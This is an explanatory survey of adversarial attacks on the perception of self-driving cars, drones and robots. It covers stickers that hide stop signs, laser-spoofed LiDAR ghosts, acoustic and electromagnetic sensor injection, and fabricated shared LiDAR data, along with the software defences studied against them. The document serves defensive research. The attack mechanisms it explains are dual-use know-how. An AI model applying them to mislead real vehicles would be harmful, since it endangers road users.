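# Software defences against adversarial inputs across the layers of AI-driven physical systems

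## What the machine senses, how its inputs are attacked, and what software can defend

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software reads sensors and drives actuators, so that computation and physical processes affect each other. Self-driving cars, drones, robot arms and power grids are examples. Many of these machines now act on what AI models infer from their sensors, so anyone who can alter what the sensors receive has some influence over what the machine does. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make the system misread the world. It may be a sticker on a stop sign, a laser pulse timed to look like an echo, or a changed number in memory. Engineers can respond by redesigning the sensor, retraining the AI model, or adding programs that check the data as it moves through the machine.

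### One camera frame through a self-driving car

Suppose a van ahead of a self-driving car begins to brake. Light from the van passes through the camera's lens and a mosaic of colour filters onto an array of light sensors. Many cameras read and digitise the array line by line (a "rolling shutter"), so the top and bottom of a frame record slightly different moments. The sensor chip corrects defective pixels, may merge several exposures to cope with glare and shadow, and sends the result down a serial link. The car's computer receives the data through a device driver, the system software that handles the camera. An image signal processor then fills in the missing colours at each pixel, removes noise, and scales or crops the picture.

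Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in security research), describe these steps and point out that they contain a feedback loop within the camera itself, because software often uses the finished image to set the exposure and gain for the next one.

The picture now goes to an object detector, a neural network that puts a box around each vehicle, pedestrian or sign and labels it. A tracker links the boxes from frame to frame. The tracker may use a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position from its past motion and corrects the prediction when a new detection arrives, and a matching step that pairs new boxes with objects already being tracked (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024, *PhySense*). The track gives the van's speed as well as its position.

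Fusion software combines this with data from other sensors. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses, and radar with radio waves. Satellite positioning and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which contains accelerometers and gyroscopes, help the car work out its own position and motion (state estimation). A prediction module extrapolates the van's path, the planner selects a lower speed, and the controller converts that into brake commands. The car slows, the van looks different in the next frame, and the cycle starts again.

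Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, find that cars, ground robots and drones use much the same modules but rely on them to different degrees. A car needs to know which lane it is in, so it relies heavily on sensor fusion and detailed maps. A ground robot relies on wheel encoders for much of its motion sensing. A drone must stay level to fly, so it depends on its IMU. In PX4, a widely used flight-control program, the low-level controller runs about 400 times a second, so each cycle, including any security check, has to fit within 2.5 milliseconds.

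Robot arms increasingly depart from this layout. Some run vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a spoken or written instruction and output movements directly. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) note in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that such a model may never expose its estimate of the scene or its plan. A defence that compares intermediate results then has fewer to compare.

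In industrial plants and power grids, the inputs are often plain measurements, and the deadlines can be very short. Hatami, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe a grid protection relay with a 4-millisecond cycle. One method authenticates recordings by detecting the faint trace that the mains frequency leaves in them, but it needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal. That is too slow to run inside the relay's loop, although the method could still check an operator's command before it reaches the relay.

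### The definition, digital and physical

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the term "evasion attack" for an attack that modifies the inputs of an already trained model so as to change its predictions. The modified inputs are adversarial examples. The standard formula treats the attack as an optimisation problem:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y_{\text{true}}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon$$

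Here *x* is the original input, *f* the model, *y*<sub>true</sub> the correct answer and *δ* the change the attacker adds. The loss *L* grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. The constraint limits the size of the change, measured by a chosen norm *p*, to at most *ε*. With the maximum norm, no pixel may change by more than *ε*. Without this bound, an attacker could replace a stop sign with a picture of a tree, and the model would be correct to answer "tree".

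This version assumes that the attacker can set pixel values exactly. A printed sticker gives no such control, because the camera will record it from many distances and angles and in whatever light there is. Yu and colleagues state the physical version in a general form, which, written as a maximisation, is:

$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(T,C)\sim P}\Big[L\big(f(T(x+\delta);C),\,y_{\text{true}}\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\Omega(\delta)$$

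*T* stands for a physical transformation such as a change of viewpoint, *C* for conditions such as ambient lighting, and *P* for the distribution from which both are drawn. The attacker now wants a high average loss over these transformations and conditions. The last term, with weight *λ*, favours physically plausible changes. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) proposed the averaging because ordinary adversarial examples tended to stop working once the viewing angle changed.

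Two features of the physical formula matter for defence. First, *P* is the attacker's guess about conditions at the time of the attack, and that guess can be poor. Liu and colleagues list viewing angle, distance, illumination, occlusion, the robot's own motion and automatic camera exposure among the conditions a physical attack has to withstand. Second, the formula measures the model's output but not the machine's motion, and fooling a car's detector does not necessarily make the car unsafe.

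### What the attacker needs

Attackers can alter an object the machine senses, inject a signal into its sensor hardware, or change data in software. These attacks require very different levels of access.

**Altered objects** include printed patches on signs, screens mounted on other vehicles and patterns cast by a projector. The sensor works as designed and records the scene accurately. The attacker needs access to the object, or at least a line of sight to it, and usually some knowledge of the model to compute a pattern. NIST classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, a black-box attacker has little or none and can at most submit queries and observe the answers, and a grey-box attacker falls in between. An adaptive attacker, who also knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it, belongs at the white-box end.

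Those requirements strongly affect practical risk. Kühr and colleagues used ISO 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, to rate 35 papers that describe attacks on the camera pipeline. They rated most of the static patches and shaped objects low risk despite their severe possible effects, often because the attacks required white-box knowledge or special equipment. They rated several attacks with light high risk, including two that needed only standard equipment and little expertise.

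**Injected signals** exploit the physics of the sensor. A LiDAR unit may register a well-timed laser pulse from elsewhere as its own echo, and sound near a gyroscope's resonant frequency can produce a false rotation reading. *SoK* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of weaknesses in sensor hardware, sorts many of these attacks into two groups. "Out-of-range" attacks use the kind of signal the sensor measures, but at a strength or frequency outside its intended range, such as ultrasound aimed at a microphone. "Cross-field" attacks use a different kind of signal, such as laser light that makes a microphone register sound. Most of the studies reviewed assume that the attacker never touches the victim's sensor. The attacker studies an identical device beforehand and then needs a suitable emitter within range. The attacker doesn't break into a computer, and the survey notes that the result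 often looks like an environmental disturbance.

**Altering data in software** requires a foothold inside the machine, such as malware, stolen credentials, or access to the channels over which its programs exchange messages. The attacker can then change an image after the camera has delivered it, so weather and viewing angle no longer matter. Kühr and colleagues found that attacks on these later layers generally have more impact but are less feasible, because an earlier attack has to succeed first. Attacking the physical link between camera and computer is also difficult. For one attack that fed false images into that link, they judged that a group of experts would need several custom-built devices within ten centimetres of the target.

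A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may read a printed notice correctly and then obey it. This related case does not fit the definition well, because nothing has misled the robot's perception. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the fault as a problem of authority, which calls for rules about who may give the robot orders.

### Defences in software, and the alternatives

A software-defined defence is a countermeasure that runs on the machine's existing hardware and that engineers can configure and update after deployment. The phrase echoes software-defined networking, which moved control of network traffic into programs that engineers could rewrite. For military platforms, the practical motive given in *White paper* (2026) is that armed forces buy hardware over decades, while the software on it must change within days or even hours. Civilian cars and factory robots have a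 milder form of the same problem.

Such defences can sit at several points on the path that the camera frame took.

| Place on the pipeline | What the defence works on | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor interface | Raw readings, their timing and their source | Looks for signs of injected, replayed or altered signals |
| Perception | Labels, boxes and tracks | Tests whether they agree with an object's motion or shape, or with another sensor |
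| State estimation | The residual: the gap between a reading and the value that a model of the machine predicted | Raises an alarm when the gap grows too large |
| Recovery | The alarm and whatever data remain trustworthy | Excludes a sensor, reconstructs its reading or switches to a simpler controller |
| Operating system | Programs, memory, messages and deadlines | Keeps a compromised program away from the others and makes sure that checks finish on time |

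The defences in the operating-system row support those in the other rows, since a check is of little use if malware can switch it off. Some designs therefore run the check in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hardware isolates from the ordinary operating system.

Hardening the AI model is also a software defence, but it changes only how the model responds to bad inputs and leaves the rest of the machine alone. The best-known method is adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. NIST counts it among the most promising approaches, along with randomised smoothing, which evaluates the model's predictions under added noise, and formal verification. Adversarial training and randomised smoothing reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and formal verification takes a great deal of computation. NIST also notes that researchers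 have repeatedly published defences tested against weak attackers, which stronger attacks then broke. Another defence is to clean the image before the model receives it, but according to *VLAGuard* (2026), a study of robot arms, this is often too slow for fast control on small onboard computers.

A more basic problem is that even a perfect model would leave the system open to attacks that training on images cannot prevent. *Physical AI* (2026) observes that a perception model can work correctly on falsified measurements, and that someone can alter a planner's valid command before it reaches the controller.

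Redesigned hardware with better filters, more linear amplifiers or shielding can block injected signals before they are digitized. Xiao and colleagues rate several of these measures as highly effective but also note drawbacks. Shielding can weaken the signal the sensor is supposed to measure, and adding an IMU to a drone requires a new circuit-board layout and changes to the flight-control algorithm. Redesign is usually impractical for sensors already in the field, and for these they ask only that the datasheet list the weakness.

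Software avoids those costs, but it uses computing time and battery power, which small machines have little of, and it can work only with the data the hardware delivers. When an interfering signal oscillates too fast for the sensor's sampling rate, the samples can form a slow, ordinary-looking wave. A program that has only those samples cannot tell this wave from a real one.

### Fu and Xu's argument

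In 2018, Kevin Fu and Wenyuan Xu wrote about transduction attacks, which exploit the physics of a sensor to manipulate its output. They mainly argued that autonomous systems should remain trustworthy even when some of their components are not.

Ordinary computer security measures such as code analysis and signed updates protect programs, but they do not stop a sensor from delivering false data to a correct program. Cryptography does not help either, because a secure processor will sign false readings as well as true ones. Verification before release cannot detect faults that arise afterwards. Engineers can estimate how likely each accidental fault is, but they cannot estimate the likelihood of attacks in the same way, because an attacker chooses which errors occur and when.

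Fu and Xu concluded from this that designers should stop trying to certify each part as trustworthy and should build systems that tolerate bad sensors, which requires software that can check sensor output continuously. Some sensors already keep internal diagnostic information that they don't pass to the software. Fu and Xu wanted manufacturers to expose it, for instance as a confidence indicator or a summary of the frequencies in the signal, so that a program could detect energy at a known resonant frequency. They also suggested comparing sensors that measure the same thing by different physical principles. They did not think software was enough by itself, and asked for circuits less prone to resonance as well.

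One of their illustrations shows a temperature display that electromagnetic interference has driven to −1409 °F, about 527 kelvin below absolute zero. A one-line range check would catch that reading but not a plausible false one, so their proposal relies on richer evidence than the reading alone. Their argument about where security has to reside is persuasive, but it concerns design, and they do not measure how well the checks work. Xu later worked with Xiao and colleagues on a survey, which concluded that feedback control, sensor fusion and AI perception each reduce the effect of some sensor attacks but that none is a complete defence.

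When a machine runs on a feedback loop, its next sensor reading is partly predictable, which helps a detector. But false readings also make the controller correct errors that do not exist. Xiao and colleagues describe stabilisers that caused shaking instead of reducing it because they received false inertial readings. A defence that discards or replaces a reading also changes the machine's next movement, and therefore its next reading.

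Software can reject correct sensor data when conditions change, even without an attacker. Fu and Xu mention an algorithm at NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, that threw out correct data from a temperature station in Alaska. The readings looked anomalous because the climate there had changed faster than the algorithm allowed for.

It is unclear whether a defence that works at one layer protects the whole machine. CPS-VO's *CAREER*, the abstract of a US research grant running until 2030, describes the interactions between self-driving software and vehicle control as a critical gap in the understanding of security. Liu and colleagues, who gathered 61 records of defences for robots and related systems, still list combining defences across layers as an open problem.

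## How an input error travels from sensor to physical action

A false sensor reading must pass through fusion, tracking, prediction, planning and control before it can change how a car moves. Each stage can shrink or enlarge the error.

Fusion may discard an object that only one sensor reports. Tracking then filters detections over time. A typical tracker creates a track only after *H* detections in a row and deletes it only after *R* misses in a row. It therefore creates no track for a false object that appears for fewer than *H* frames, and it keeps the track of a real object through a short gap in detection. But if a false object does get a track, the tracker also keeps that track until *R* misses in a row.

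A velocity error produces a position error that grows with how far ahead the system predicts. If a neighbouring car is wrongly given a sideways speed of 1 m/s, its predicted position two seconds ahead will be off by 2 m. The planner works with thresholds, so it may not react if the neighbour's predicted path stays clear of its own car's path, but brake hard if the two cross. A correction can also come too late, because once the car is closer to a stop line than its braking distance, it will cross the line whatever the detector reports.

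### The error propagation graph

In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues devised the System Error Propagation Graph, a notation for tracing the resulting errors. Each node is an attack, an error inside the system, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Transitions link the nodes, and each has a condition that must hold for the error to pass. A transition may start from several nodes, as when a car overlooks an obstacle only if its camera and its LiDAR both miss it.

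Most conditions refer to attributes of the nodes. Three of these take the values low, medium or high:

- **Precision** is how closely the attacker controls the error.
- **Continuity** is how steadily the error persists from frame to frame.
- **Intensity** is how far the error exceeds ordinary faults.

Other attributes record whether the error moves and how close to the victim it appears.

The values change along the way according to set rules. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames has at most medium continuity, but tracking can raise this to high by bridging the frames where the attack fails. An error can enter trajectory prediction only if its continuity is high, and it can cause hard braking or a collision only if it is close to the car.

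Zhang and colleagues describe two paths from a false LiDAR object to braking. The object is a "ghost" vehicle that an attacker creates with timed laser pulses. On the direct path, the detector reports a vehicle just ahead and the planner brakes. This requires a ghost at close range, and placing one within 5 m remains difficult against modern sensors. On the longer path, the ghost appears at medium range and moves. The tracker follows it, the prediction module extends its track into the car's path, and the planner brakes to avoid the predicted conflict. Both paths start with the same kind of detection error, but at medium range the error becomes dangerous only at the prediction stage.

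A defence can stop an error without eliminating it, by pushing one of its attributes below the level needed to affect the next stage. Filters at the sensor reduce the intensity or continuity of the attack itself. Fusion adds the condition that the attacked sensor must outweigh the others. Monitors on the control software act on the planning error, but they work best against large or lasting deviations.

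The graphs are tools for reasoning and do not give probabilities. Two experts drew each graph independently from the published work and then resolved their disagreements. Evidence for the fusion conditions is particularly limited, because researchers had tested only 4 of the 59 attacks on detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion. The survey also leaves out end-to-end driving, in which one neural network maps sensor data to a path or to control commands.

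### Stop-sign attacks that tracking absorbed

The best-known measurement of this absorption comes from Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They noticed that published studies of attacks on road-object detectors measured success in frames and never tested whether a car would break a traffic rule. They paired three attacks that hide stop signs (RP2, SIB and FTE) with four object detectors, in five combinations.

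The team printed the altered signs, set them up at the roadside and filmed them at distances from 45 m to 4 m. They measured how often the detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They entered these rates into a driving simulator, which randomly dropped detections to match them. The simulated car had a Kalman-filter tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving system and standard controllers.

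Averaged over all distances, the attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of frames. The car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, with ten runs for each condition.

The 71% figure is for the RP2 attack on the detector YOLO v2, and it mostly reflects the detector's short range. The average gives each distance range equal weight, and YOLO v2 did not detect even an unaltered sign beyond 20 m. Scored the same way, the unaltered sign would be "hidden" in 66% of frames. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLO v2 detected the patched sign slightly more often than the unaltered one.

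| Distance | YOLO v2, clean sign | YOLO v2, RP2 | YOLO v3, clean sign | YOLO v3, SIB | YOLO v3, redesigned FTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 80.1% | 38.2% | 0.6% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 100% | 90.4% | 6.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

*Share of frames in which the detector found the sign, from Wang, Luo and colleagues. The last column is an attack they designed themselves, described below.*

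A short calculation shows why SIB failed against YOLO v3 at 30 mph. The braking distance at that speed is about 15 m. At 20 frames a second the car moves 0.67 m per frame, so it records seven or eight frames between 20 m and 15 m. The detector misses the sign in 9.6% of them. Apollo's tracker creates a track after four detections in a row and deletes it after six misses in a row. If every frame were an independent draw, the chance of six given frames all being misses would be

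$$0.096^6\approx 8\times10^{-7}$$

A track that exists at 20 m will therefore almost certainly still exist at 15 m. If there is no track yet, one will probably form, because the chance of four detections in a row between 25 m and the braking point is at least roughly 90%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues then designed an attack that accounted for the whole vehicle, concentrating it on the distances at which a missed detection can still affect the outcome, between the braking distance and the limit of the detector's range. The attack's average success rate rose from about 55% to 73% over all frames, but from 31% to 69% within this critical range. The average stop-sign violation rate rose from zero to about 70%.

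The calculation also fits the results for the redesigned FTE attack. Under this attack, YOLO v3 detects the sign in 6% of frames between 15 and 20 m, so the chance of detecting it in four given consecutive frames is about 1 in 77,000. At 30 mph, the car ran the sign every time. At 25 mph, the braking distance is only about 10 m, so the detector has another nine frames, with a 65% chance of finding the sign in each. A track then has a roughly even chance of forming in time, and the car ran the sign in four of ten runs.

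This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulator also drew each frame independently. On a real road, consecutive frames show the same sign at nearly the same size, angle and lighting, so misses tend to cluster. In the extreme case, a 9.6% miss rate could mean that the car never detects the sign on about one approach in ten and detects it in every frame on the others. The car would then run about one sign in ten, far more than the calculation predicts. Clustering can also help the defender, because if an attack hides the sign in 94% of frames, the remaining detections may fall close enough together to start a track.

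The result of zero stop-sign violations also depends on the car's settings and the object being hidden, so it does not show that attacks on detectors are harmless in general. When the car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6.0, the original FTE attack caused violations in 20% of runs at 35 mph with Apollo's tracker settings, and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Gentler braking lengthens the braking distance at that speed from about 20 m to 36 m, and the attack hides the sign much more reliably at the longer distance. With an existing patch that hides pedestrians, printed on a T-shirt without any redesign, the simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs on average.

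### PASS, and the effect of speed

A year earlier, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), a team that included several of the same researchers, had found a similar gap in *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving*, a survey of 53 papers. They also built a shared test platform called PASS (Platform for Autonomous driving Safety and Security), in which a bridge carries sensor data from a simulator to the driving software and driving commands back. Researchers can plug in attacks or defences, and the platform calculates both frame-by-frame success and outcomes such as collisions and stop-line violations. The team chose simulation partly because a suitable real vehicle costs about $250,000.

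One case study tested three stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed, lighting and weather. All three were very effective against the detector. ShapeShifter, for example, hid the sign in over 90% of frames within 10 m. Yet RP2 and SIB caused no stop-sign violations, and ShapeShifter caused them only at 10 mph. The tracker already had a track for the sign by the time it disappeared from the detector's output. The car takes about 45 frames to cover 10 m at 10 mph, compared with 15 at 30 mph, so at low speed the attack could hide the sign long enough for the tracker to drop it.

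The team checked the simulator by comparing ShapeShifter's simulated detection results with those from 20 real drives. The average correlation was 0.75, which supports the simulated detector, but the comparison did not directly test simulated braking. The survey also cites an estimate that hiding an object in up to 98% of frames may not disrupt tracking.

Other groups now test at more than one level. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 stop-sign result as a central reason for running closed-loop tests on hardware. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) studies pedestrians wearing T-shirts with adversarial patches. It tests first whether the patch misleads the detector and then whether the simulated car stops. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that includes 23 digital and 10 physical attacks and can run with simulated software, real hardware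 or a whole vehicle in the loop.

### Commercial cars and their memory for signs

Cars on sale may handle signs differently from open-source software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from best-selling US brands. Because the cars' own software is secret, they used publicly available detectors to design RP2, SIB and FTE stickers, then put the stickers on stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

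The attacks failed in every run for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. The other two combinations, both involving stop-sign recognition in the same car, succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for attacks transferred to unfamiliar models.

The researchers also found that three of the four cars store a sign's type and location until they have driven past it. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and drove on. The three cars still treated the sign as present, whereas an ordinary tracker would have dropped it after about three seconds.

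Such memory changes what an attacker has to achieve. Divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let *f*<sub>j</sub> be the attack's success rate in stretch *j*. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed in every stretch. To create a fake sign, it needs to succeed only once:

$$P_{\text{hide}}=\prod_{j=1}^{m}f_j\qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}}=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

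If a car remembers the signs it detects, a hiding attack must succeed in every stretch of road, while a fake sign has to succeed in only one. With a 50% success rate in each of five stretches, the hiding attack works 3% of the time and the fake sign 97%. Wang, Xie and colleagues rescored published hiding attacks to account for this memory, using the detectors the attacks had originally targeted. RP2's success rate fell from 57% to 6.6% and SIB's from 87% to 45%, while a fake sign made with the SIB method had a success rate of 88%. Memory is therefore a good defence against attacks that hide signs, but it makes fake signs more effective unless the car checks that a sign is genuine before storing it.

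Memory may not explain the road results, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that failed twice had it. The attacks may have failed on most cars because the stickers were computed for a different detector. The tests also took place at 5 mph in a rooftop car park. Slow driving gives a car with memory more chances to store the sign, so hiding attacks might work better at normal road speeds. But slow driving helped the attacker against the tracker in PASS, which eventually deletes a hidden sign.

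Three of these studies (on stop signs, PASS and commercial cars) come from overlapping teams at the University of California, Irvine, so their results, though consistent, are not fully independent.

### Small errors that grow

Later stages can also turn an error too small for most detectors to catch into an emergency stop. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies cars that share processed LiDAR data so that each can detect objects outside its own view. The attacker controls one of these cars, so its messages carry valid credentials and pass authentication.

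The attacker shifts the apparent position of a real vehicle near the victim by at most 0.5 m in each frame. Over three frames, these shifts add up to a tracking error of about 1.4 m. The prediction module treats the drift as the start of a manoeuvre, and its forecasts are off by 3 to 5 m on average.

The team then ran the attack in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with the victim car reacting at every step. In 9 of 12 runs, the car braked on a clear road because a vehicle in the next lane seemed to be moving into its lane. It slowed by 11.7 km/h on average. In a second scenario, the attack made a stopped vehicle seem to be outside the lane. The car braked late in 4 of 10 runs, and the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5.

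Existing defences detected few of these attacks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, a method that compares maps of occupied space caught 5% to 13% of them. Two methods that compare the shared data caught 4% to 9%, close to the 5% expected by chance. Those two methods average their comparison over about 140,000 locations, and the attack alters about 50 of them.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao's own defence, PoseGuard, selects objects whose forecasts could affect the car's plan, checks whether the shared data and the car's own sensors disagree about them, and compares the data only inside those objects' boxes. It detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in simulated traffic and about half in recordings from real roads. PoseGuard relies mainly on the attacker amplifying the false data. In the simulated data, it caught only 9% to 15% of attacks without amplification, although these move objects less reliably.

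### AD²: camera attacks on end-to-end driving

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reports much greater damage than the stop-sign studies. It tested two end-to-end driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, in CARLA, on one 1,130 m route with dense traffic. Both agents combine cameras with LiDAR, but the attacks altered only the camera images. One attack simulated the blur that can occur when sound disturbs a camera's stabiliser. Another added faint patterns that produce ghost objects, and a third added the coloured strips that electromagnetic interference can leave in an image. The attacker could not query the agents or inspect their parameters.

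The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7.

| Blurred frames | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.13 | 1.5 |

*Driving scores from Sahu and colleagues.*

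Continuous blur cut Transfuser's score by more than 99%, as it had 11 collisions and ran three red lights. When only one frame in 11 was blurred, about two a second, Transfuser finished the route and kept to its lane as well as it did without blur, but it hit two vehicles. Those two collisions alone account for its score of 36 (0.6 × 0.6).

The score is a coarse measure, since a single collision with another vehicle removes 40% of it. The values are exact products of the penalties, as one would expect from one run per setting. The simulator has some randomness, and a small early change in steering alters the traffic the car meets later.

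Some of the other results are hard to interpret. Medium interference on every fourth frame left Transfuser's score at 100, while the same interference on every 11th frame cut it to 21.6. Interfuser, which timed out on the clean route because it stopped too often, scored 100 under some of the attacks. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on whether the distortion happens to cover something important, but it would take more runs to distinguish this from chance.

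*ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of driving models that reason in words, subtracts the deviation already present in an unattacked run and counts an attack as successful only if the excess stays above a threshold for several consecutive steps. The continuous-blur result is large enough that it would probably remain after this correction, but many of the smaller differences might not.

The detector, also called AD², uses the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. A small neural network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One attention module compares the cameras, a second compares the current images with the previous ones, and a final layer labels the current images as normal or as one of the three attacks. Sahu and colleagues trained the detector on one route and tested it on 4,450 samples from another. It labelled every sample correctly, taking 0.16 milliseconds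 per sample on a graphics card.

AD² achieved its perfect score under favourable conditions. It had trained on the same three attacks it was tested on, and the attacker did not know about it. Methods that looked only for departures from normal images detected the blur but largely missed the ghost objects and the interference, so an unfamiliar attack might also get past AD². The researchers never connected the detector to the car, so they measured how the attacks affected driving but tested the defence only on how it labelled images. They leave the response to an alarm, such as switching to a backup controller or parking safely, to future work.

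### Why the results differ

Much of the difference comes from the task. A stop sign stays still and a car has several seconds to detect it, so a few good detections at the right distance are enough, and the tracker fills in the missed ones. In dense traffic, vehicles and pedestrians keep moving, so an old track is a poor substitute for a current image. The T-shirt patch fits this pattern, since it caused collisions in the same pipeline that had withstood the stop-sign attacks.

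Software design probably contributes too. The stop-sign pipeline has a separate tracker with explicit rules for creating and deleting tracks, while Transfuser turns fused images and LiDAR data into waypoints for the controller without a separate tracking stage. Interfuser generally lost less performance than Transfuser, which Sahu and colleagues attribute to its additional safety controller. A test of two agents on one route is too small to show how much each feature contributes.

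The tests also differ in how much power they give the attacker. Wang, Luo and colleagues used printed signs and measured what the detector found at each distance. Sahu and colleagues used software to distort the images from all cameras at once, on a fixed schedule. Producing the same effect on a moving car with sound or radio waves would be much harder. On the other hand, the stop-sign studies count only one kind of failure at one place, whereas a kilometre of driving in traffic includes many moments when a bad frame could cause a failure.

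### Consequences for judging defences

A defence test needs an attack that changes how the undefended car behaves. Against SIB at 30 mph, any defence would finish with no violations, even one that did nothing. The redesigned attack is a much better test, especially when an adaptive attacker uses it.

The value of a perception defence depends on the stages after it, so a single accuracy figure is not enough to judge it. Suppose a car has seven frames in which to register a sign before it must brake, and that detections are independent between frames. If its tracker needs four detections in a row, the defence has to restore detection in about 93% of frames to give a 90% chance of forming a track. If the car instead stores a sign after a single detection, 28% is enough for the same chance of storing it. However, the second design also stores more false signs. With a false-detection rate of 1%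 per frame, it has about a 7% chance of storing one in the same seven frames.

An alarm helps only if it comes while the car can still brake in time and some part of the software responds to it. Attacks that slow perception can use up the time left to brake, even if the software detects every object correctly.

When a car fails in a closed-loop test, it can be hard to tell which component was responsible. To address this, *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) tests the same image changes on the model alone, on the hardware in a simulated loop and on a real vehicle on a public road. Repeating the tests at all three levels with a defence switched on and then off would show where the defence stops an error and whether the car would have been safe without it.

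## Checking signals at the sensor interface

Software can first catch a false reading when it arrives from the sensor, before any AI model uses it. At this point a program has the raw numbers and their timestamps, and can sometimes adjust how the sensor measures.

### How an injected signal becomes a reading

Yan, Shin and colleagues (2020), in *A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security*, describe a sensor as a chain of components, each of which turns one signal into the next:

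$$x_{i+1}=f_i(x_i,\,n_i)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the proper signal entering component *i*, and *n*<sub>i</sub> is noise. An attacker adds their own signal to the noise at one or more stages. Each component treats its input as valid, which Yan, Shin and colleagues call a "chain of blind trust".

The accelerometers in phones and drones contain a tiny mass on springs. Acceleration displaces the mass, and a circuit turns the displacement into a voltage. An amplifier enlarges the voltage, a low-pass filter removes fast oscillations, and an analogue-to-digital converter samples the result at regular intervals. Sound also pushes the mass, and near the resonant frequency it pushes it a long way. Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, confirmed on a vibrating platform that the two effects simply add up:

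$$\hat{s}(t)=s(t)+A\cos(2\pi F_a t+\varphi)$$

The true acceleration is *s*(*t*), and the second term is a tone of frequency *F*<sub>a</sub>. The filter ought to remove the tone, because most of the accelerometers they analysed resonated above 2.5 kHz and could not measure motion faster than 750 Hz. But real filters weaken high frequencies gradually, so part of the tone can get through. The converter then samples it too slowly and turns it into a slow false wave, an effect called aliasing. With *F*<sub>s</sub> samples a second, the tone appears at

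$$F_{\text{alias}}=|F_a-kF_s|,\qquad k=\text{the whole number nearest to }F_a/F_s$$

If the tone's frequency is an exact multiple of the sampling rate, it looks like constant acceleration.

A strong tone can also exceed the amplifier's range, so that the amplifier clips the tone's peaks. If it clips one side of the wave more than the other, the average voltage shifts, and the filter passes this shift because its frequency is low. Trippel and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers. Fifteen gave fluctuating false readings and 13 gave constant ones. They played the tones at about 110 decibels from a speaker 10 cm from each sensor, so the results show how susceptible the sensors are but not the distance at which an attack would work.

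Electromagnetic interference enters a camera through its wiring. Xiao and colleagues explain that wires act as unintended antennas, most strongly when their length is near a quarter of the wavelength, and that attackers have used this effect on amplifier inputs, converters and communication cables. In a rolling-shutter camera, a short burst can corrupt one band of lines while leaving the other lines intact and the file format valid.

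Fu and Xu's point about cryptography applies to all of these attacks, because a sensor can encrypt or sign a reading only after digitising it. According to *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, the step from physical quantity to analogue signal "fundamentally cannot be authenticated".

### Randomising the sampling times

An attacker can produce a steady false reading by aliasing only if they know when the converter will sample. Trippel and colleagues make those times unpredictable by delaying each sample by a random amount, then average the results.

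In one example of an acoustic attack, the target is an accelerometer that resonates at 3,280 Hz and takes 150 samples a second. The attacker plays a tone at 3,300 Hz, which is 22 × 150, so the tone completes exactly 22 cycles between samples and every sample falls at the same point in the cycle. If the tone has an amplitude of 1 g inside the sensor and the samples fall on its peaks, a motionless device reports a steady 1 g.

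The defence picks each delay at random between zero and *T*, the length of one resonant cycle (1/3,280 of a second, or 305 microseconds). The samples now fall all over the tone's cycle, and the largest steady error that can remain is

$$A\,\frac{|\sin(\pi F_aT)|}{\pi F_aT}\approx 0.006\ \text{g}$$

The tone still scatters individual samples, with a standard deviation of about 0.71 g. Averaging *n* samples divides this by √*n*, so reducing it to 0.1 g takes 50 samples, or a third of a second. Averaging for that long also removes most real motion faster than about 3 Hz. That loss may be acceptable in a step counter, but a drone's stabilising loop would need a much higher sampling rate.

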